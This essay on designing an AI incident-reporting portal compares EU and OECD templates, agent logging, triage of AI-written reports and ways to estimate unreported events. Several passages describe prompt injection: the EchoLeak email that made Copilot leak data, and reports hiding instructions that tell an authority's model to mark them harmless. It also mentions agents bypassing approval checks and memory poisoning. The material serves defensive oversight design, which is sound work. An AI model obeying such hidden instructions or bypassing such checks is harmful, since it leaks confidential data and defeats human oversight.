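An AI authority should ask for a few basic facts first, send them to the right bodies and collect the full explanation later. The EU's two reporting templates broadly work this way, but neither was designed around AI agents, and the one for high-risk systems can leave out people harmed by a system they never used. To find out whether a portal works, the authority also needs to estimate how many events went unreported. The most convincing test would be to open the portal to some sectors or states before others, and the authority would have to start collecting data well before launch.

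### Four sets of questions

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025) is a draft form for high-risk systems. The provider first enters administrative facts, such as the receiving authority, the dates of the incident and its detection, and the category of harm. The provider then identifies the system and describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause in a single box. The provider can leave the root cause for the final report.

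The form makes it fairly safe to file early. A provider can later close the case as "non-reportable" if it explains why, and the form states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed. But the form does little to help a provider decide whether to file. For example, one box reads "Harm to a person's health" but omits the AI Act's condition that the harm be serious.

The template for the most capable general-purpose models follows the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm act legal, lists nine items, seven of which belong in the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and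 any recommendations to the authorities. A root-cause analysis and related patterns, such as near misses, can follow. The provider must update an unresolved case every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The high-risk form has a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, but act legal suggests that the general-purpose template lacks one.

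The OECD designed its framework for use in many countries by anyone who wants to report an incident. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29 that appeared in at least three sources or added an essential detail. Only seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The European Commission wants its approach to align with this framework, but its questions still differ considerably from the OECD's.

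CSET designed its proposed components mainly for mandatory reports but also wants them to inform voluntary ones. The table draws partly on a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues.

| | EU form for high-risk systems | EU template for general-purpose models | OECD framework | CSET components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | Authority, dates, category of harm, short description | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model | Seven mandatory criteria | Type of incident, harm, technical data, people affected, context |
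| Left for later | Root cause, review of the risk assessment | Root cause, related patterns | No set stages, but 22 criteria are not mandatory | Little |
| Cause | One open question, then the provider's analysis | Chain of events, then root cause | Direct cause or contributing factor, with detailed categories | Detailed categories from the start |
| Severity | Category of harm and number of users affected | Description of the harm and its victims | Type and severity of harm, and groups affected | Severity, plus how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |
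| System | EU database number, software version, serial or batch number | Model involved | Setting, autonomy, other systems involved | Technical documents describing the model, system and data |

The EU's staged approach suits a first report better than detailed questions about causes, because providers rarely know the cause within days. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless an investigation follows.

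The high-risk form's question about the number of "users affected" could also produce misleading answers. If one recruiter used a faulty CV-sorting tool on 4,000 applicants, the provider could truthfully answer "one", even though the people harmed were the applicants it wrongly rejected. The form also has no separate field for the date the deployer became aware of the incident, although the legal deadline can run from that date.

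The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose avoids the first problem by having reporters count affected users and non-users separately. Reporters also mark each date and number as known, estimated or unknown. With this option, the Ugandan clinicians whose patients couldn't remember when a side effect began could have ticked "unknown" instead of guessing. Reporters also describe what the system did before explaining why, so that their theories don't replace the observed facts.

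A joint portal could use this template for the first report and add the question from the EU's high-risk form about whether the sender has already reported the incident under another law.

### What agents add

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. A report form designed for one wrong answer from one model will miss much of what happened in an incident involving an agent.

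In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. They look for causes in the system (its training or standing instructions), the context (a misleading web page or a broken tool) and "cognitive errors", such as overlooking an input or choosing a bad plan. The term "cognitive errors" describes observable behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

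They illustrate the method with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot found by outside researchers. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public accounts describe the attack, but they don't show whether Copilot misclassified the hidden instructions as the user's own or classified them correctly as foreign and followed them anyway. These failures might need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs to tell them apart.

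Those logs can contain private messages and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues divide the information between the report and the company's own archive.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant extracts with sensitive details removed | Full inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning |
| System | Exact version, settings and links to public documents | Training details, a log of changes and, in severe cases, access to rerun the system |
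| Tools | Name, version and what each tool lets the agent do | Each attempted action, the tool's response and any errors |

A model's written reasoning can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its decision. Investigators should treat this reasoning as a lead and check it against the model's recorded actions.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* adds fields for agents with compromised security. It separates the tools an agent could use from those it used, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised. For example, if an agent deletes files and was supposed to get a manager's approval first, investigators need to know whether the manager approved the deletion, the agent bypassed the check, or someone had switched the check off.

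The paper also calls for a record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which person or agent delegated the task, and whose identity the agent used. Its list includes authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. A portal should never accept a working token, because anyone who stole the report could use the token. An account name or the number of a cancelled token would usually be enough.

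Evidence can disappear before anyone knows they need it. The AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that an attacker may corrupt an agent's memory so gradually that nobody notices for longer than that. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer for usage policy violations, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for no storage at all. A portal should therefore send a request to preserve the logs as soon as it receives the first report about an agent. This takes almost no effort from the reporter and may matter more than any field on the form.

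### A chatbot on an emergency line

Suppose a city uses a chatbot to sort residents' texts to its emergency line. A resident reports a smell of gas, and the chatbot marks the message as not urgent. Two hours later, an explosion badly burns the resident. The chatbot has also sent the resident's address to another caller.

Systems that classify emergency calls are on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The example assumes that the postponed rules apply and that one national portal serves both the AI authority and the data protection authority.

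1. The line's duty manager files a first report that evening. The portal asks what happened, when, which product was involved, who suffered harm, whether the danger continues and how to reach the sender. The manager marks the cause as unknown and finishes in ten minutes.
2. The manager has mentioned the misdirected address, so the portal adds the questions that data protection law requires. It doesn't show questions about other laws, such as those on financial services.
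3. The portal looks up the chatbot's registration number and sends the report to the two authorities. Each sees the parts it has a legal right to see.
4. The case gets a number, which everyone uses from then on. The portal invites the chatbot's provider to file its own report within 15 days and fills in the facts that the city has agreed to share.
5. The next day, the resident's brother complains through the public form. The portal notices the same product, place and time, and a member of staff confirms the match. The brother also mentions a neighbour whose message about gas went unanswered a week earlier, so staff open a second case.
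6. On day four the resident dies. The city updates the case, and the portal moves the provider's deadline from day 15 to day 10. The provider reports on day nine that it had recently changed the chatbot's instructions, which now treat smells as complaints about rubbish.
7. The authority tells the manager and the brother what it has found and what the provider must do next.
8. Other cities that use the chatbot get a direct warning the same day. A month later, the authority publishes a short account of the fault, without the resident's details, for anyone who builds or buys similar systems.

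The city's first report covers its data protection duty, but the provider still has to file under the AI Act. The portal saves the provider some typing and, more importantly, notifies it of the incident on the first evening.

The manager might not realise that sending an address to the wrong person is a data breach, and would then never see the relevant questions. The portal should therefore ask about facts ("Did anyone see information meant for someone else?") instead of legal categories, and send every "don't know" answer to a member of staff.

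Routing may also depend on facts the reporter doesn't have. *Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that providers report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority if they built the system on their own general-purpose model. A duty manager can't be expected to know who made the model behind a chatbot, but the registration record should contain this information.

An authority can test its rules on old cases before launching the portal. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied eight escalation criteria to ten real incidents, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm. They found that the criteria depend on supporting infrastructure, including clear definitions, and that some design patterns cause incidents to be systematically missed. An authority could run OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki through its draft questions in an afternoon.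 If the result was that the company had nothing to report, the authority could decide whether it agreed.

If staff miss a duplicate report, they investigate one event twice, but wrongly joining reports of two events may hide a pattern, as would have happened if the neighbour's message had been merged into the resident's case. The second mistake is usually worse, so software should suggest matches and people should confirm them. Staff should also link the accounts without deleting any.

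The last two steps are easy to neglect because no reporter expects them by a legal deadline. If other cities had not been warned, the provider would still have fixed the fault eventually, but another gas leak might have happened first.

### Reports sent or written by software

Large companies will want to send reports directly from their systems. This avoids copying errors and can supply the exact software version, the time and the sequence of an agent's actions. But a person would still need to add anything missing from the logs, such as an explosion.

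Automatic submission could also flood an authority with alerts. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies' own monitoring tools already produce so many alerts that staff struggle to check them. A sensible rule would let software prepare a report but require a named employee to confirm that an incident has probably occurred. An exception makes sense when a delay could endanger lives, provided the portal labels the message as unconfirmed.

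A language model can turn a few notes into a clear report, which could help a small clinic or someone writing in a second language. It can also produce a long, confidently worded report about an event that barely matters or never happened. Reviewers could once spot weak reports by their blank fields and poor explanations, but a model can fill every field.

If AI tools increase the number of reports, an authority could act on fewer of those that need action. Suppose, as an illustration, that it can review 100 reports a week and receives exactly 100, of which 20 need action. AI tools then raise the number to 300 a week, of which 25 need action. If staff review reports in the order they arrive, they will reach only about eight of those 25 in the first week, compared with all 20 before, and the backlog will grow by 200 reports a week.

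The authority could use AI to rank incoming reports, but for staff to reach 20 important reports again, the ranking would have to place 80 per cent of the important ones in the top third. Staff should also read a random sample of low-ranked reports every week, since otherwise nobody would discover what the ranking misses.

The ranking tool would be a target too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that attackers could exploit agents that file or analyse incident reports. Like the EchoLeak email, a report might contain a hidden instruction, in this case telling the authority's model to mark the report as harmless or to reveal other reports. A model that reads unchecked submissions should therefore be unable to close cases, send messages or open other companies' files.

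Banning AI-written reports would be hard to enforce and would deter some honest reporters. It would be better to ask for details that are harder to invent, such as a product registration number, an extract from a log or a telephone number that staff can call. Members of the public often can't supply the first two, so staff should review reports with any of these details sooner, but still accept reports without them.

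### Estimating what nobody reported

Capture-recapture can estimate how many events an authority has missed. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch. If 15 per cent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 15 per cent of the fish in the lake.

An AI authority could use its own list of events as the first catch and a list compiled from press reports as the second. The estimated total is

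N = n1 × n2 / m

where *n1* is the number of events on the official list, *n2* the number on the press list and *m* the number on both. With 60 official events, 80 press events and 12 on both lists, N is 60 × 80 / 12 = 400. The official list therefore covers 60 of 400 events, or 15 per cent. The two lists together contain 128 different events, so about 272 appear on neither.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 matches. A standard correction for small samples gives about 380 events, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of very roughly 220 to 540. Matching errors also affect the estimate. If staff overlooked three of the 12 matches, the simple formula would give 533 events instead of 400. Both lists must also cover the same period, places and kinds of event, so someone has to remove press stories below the reporting threshold.

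The method's main assumption is that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. This is doubtful for AI incidents, because journalists and regulators both tend to notice a death and miss a quiet error in a credit-scoring tool. Suppose the true numbers are as follows.

| | All events | Official list | Press list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous events | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
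| Quiet events | 600 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 720 | 60 | 80 | 12 |

The totals on the lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives 400, but the true number is 720 and the official list covers only 8 per cent of events. The formula gives the right answer when applied to each group separately (30 × 40 / 10 = 120 and 30 × 40 / 2 = 600). An authority should therefore make separate estimates for events of different severity or from different sectors, though an estimate based on two matches would be little better than a guess.

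The formula can also give too high a total if journalists mostly cover consumer chatbots and firms mostly report faults in industrial systems, because the lists will then share few events. If the press archive adds events because the authority has published them, the overlap will grow and the estimate will fall, even though nobody has reported anything new.

Statisticians can't tell from two lists alone how strongly the lists depend on each other. A third list, such as insurance claims or complaints to consumer groups, would let them test for some kinds of dependence. Adding more lists doesn't help count events that nobody noticed. If a triage tool ranks some patients slightly too low and no doctor ever suspects it, the event can't appear on any list, and the estimate leaves it out. The result is best read as an estimate of the events that somebody could have reported.

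The method could still help to evaluate a portal. If the bias stays roughly constant, a rise in estimated coverage from 15 to 25 per cent would suggest an improvement, even if both figures are too high.

### Completeness, delay and action

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the aims of the EU's reporting duty as early warning, accountability, timely correction and transparency. An authority needs metrics for those aims as well as an estimate of coverage.

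A completeness score like vigiGrade, which is used for drug reports, could give the most weight to the facts investigators need most. It should treat "unknown" differently from a blank, since staff can use an "unknown" to decide what to ask next. The authority could count the "unknown" answers in first reports and check how many it has resolved after 60 days. This would measure its own follow-up as well as the companies' reporting. To check accuracy, staff could compare a random sample of reports with the companies' logs.

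The delay between an event and the response to it has four stages: detecting the event, realising that it is reportable, filing the first report, and acting on the report. A portal mainly affects the third. If firms take 90 days to detect a fault and ten to report it, a portal that halves the reporting time cuts the total only from 100 days to 95. The average delay could even rise after a successful launch, because the portal might attract reports of old events that firms had never reported.

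The share of reports that lead to action can fall even when the authority acts on more events. Suppose the number of reported events rises from 100 to 200 a year, and the number that lead to a fix, a warning or an investigation rises from 30 to 45. The authority has acted on 15 more events, but the share has fallen from 30 per cent to 22.5 per cent. It should therefore publish both the number and the share. It should also say what it counts as an action, so that it can't raise the share just by sending every reporter a standard letter.

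### A launch that tests the portal

A staggered launch makes it possible to separate the portal's effect from other changes that year. The authority opens the portal to some sectors or states first, keeps the separate channels in the others, and compares how reporting changes in the two groups. If every firm switched on the same day, there would be no second group to compare against.

The figures below are invented.

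| Events reported per quarter | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors with the portal | 40 | 66 | +65% |
| Sectors still waiting | 50 | 60 | +20% |

Reports rose by 20 per cent even without the portal, perhaps because more firms were using AI. At that rate, the first group's reports would presumably have risen from 40 to 48 without it. They reached 66, so the estimated increase due to the portal is about 38 per cent (66 / 48 = 1.375).

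This works only if reporting in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. A lottery should decide who goes first, because volunteers would be the best-organised authorities and keenest firms, whose reporting might have grown faster anyway. Definitions, deadlines and penalties must stay the same in both groups, or the test will repeat the problem with Europe's drug database, where a new duty began on the day the channels merged. Both groups should also get the same training and publicity about the duty to report, so that the only difference is the portal.

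Comparing states may give cleaner results than comparing sectors. A company that sells the same software to banks and schools would probably use the portal for both once it had an account, even if schools were not supposed to use it yet. Companies also operate across state borders, but where an event occurs usually determines where they must report it.

The biggest difficulty will probably be the small number of incidents. Even a simple comparison of two equal groups needs around 200 reported events in the group without the portal to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need more if events occurred in clusters. A country that receives 20 reports a year could learn more from a joint test with other countries than from its own.

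The authority should begin collecting data at least a year before the first group starts:

- every report to every authority, with duplicates matched so that it can count separate events;
- the dates of the event, its detection and the first report;
- the severity of each event, graded by staff who don't know which channel the report came through;
- blank and unknown answers, and how many hours the firm spent on the report;
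- an independent list of events from the press or other sources;
- the number of AI systems in use in each sector or state.

The last item matters, since reports may double simply because twice as many hospitals have bought triage tools. The independent list can similarly show whether incidents became more common in one group than in the other.

Europe could collect such data because the AI Act's reporting duty for stand-alone high-risk systems should start well before any EU-wide portal opens. However, the first months of a new duty are a poor baseline because firms are still learning that it exists. This is another reason to stagger the launch instead of comparing one year with the next, since firms in the waiting group should be learning about the duty at the same time.

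Researchers should count events by the date they happened, since firms may hold back reports in the last weeks before a portal opens. They should also follow both groups for at least two years if they can, because some of the gains in drug safety reporting faded within a year. Waiting that long conflicts with giving everyone a useful portal quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to open it to the waiting group after a year and keep measuring, though the researchers would then have no comparison group.

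Authorities with too few incidents for these methods can run a smaller experiment. They could give 200 firms the same five invented incidents, assign half the firms at random to the portal and half to the existing forms, and record how many find the right authority, how long they take and what they leave out. The experiment would take weeks instead of years and would expose confusing questions before firms had to answer them in a real emergency. It would not measure firms' willingness to report, because reporting an invented incident carries no risk of a fine or a lawsuit.
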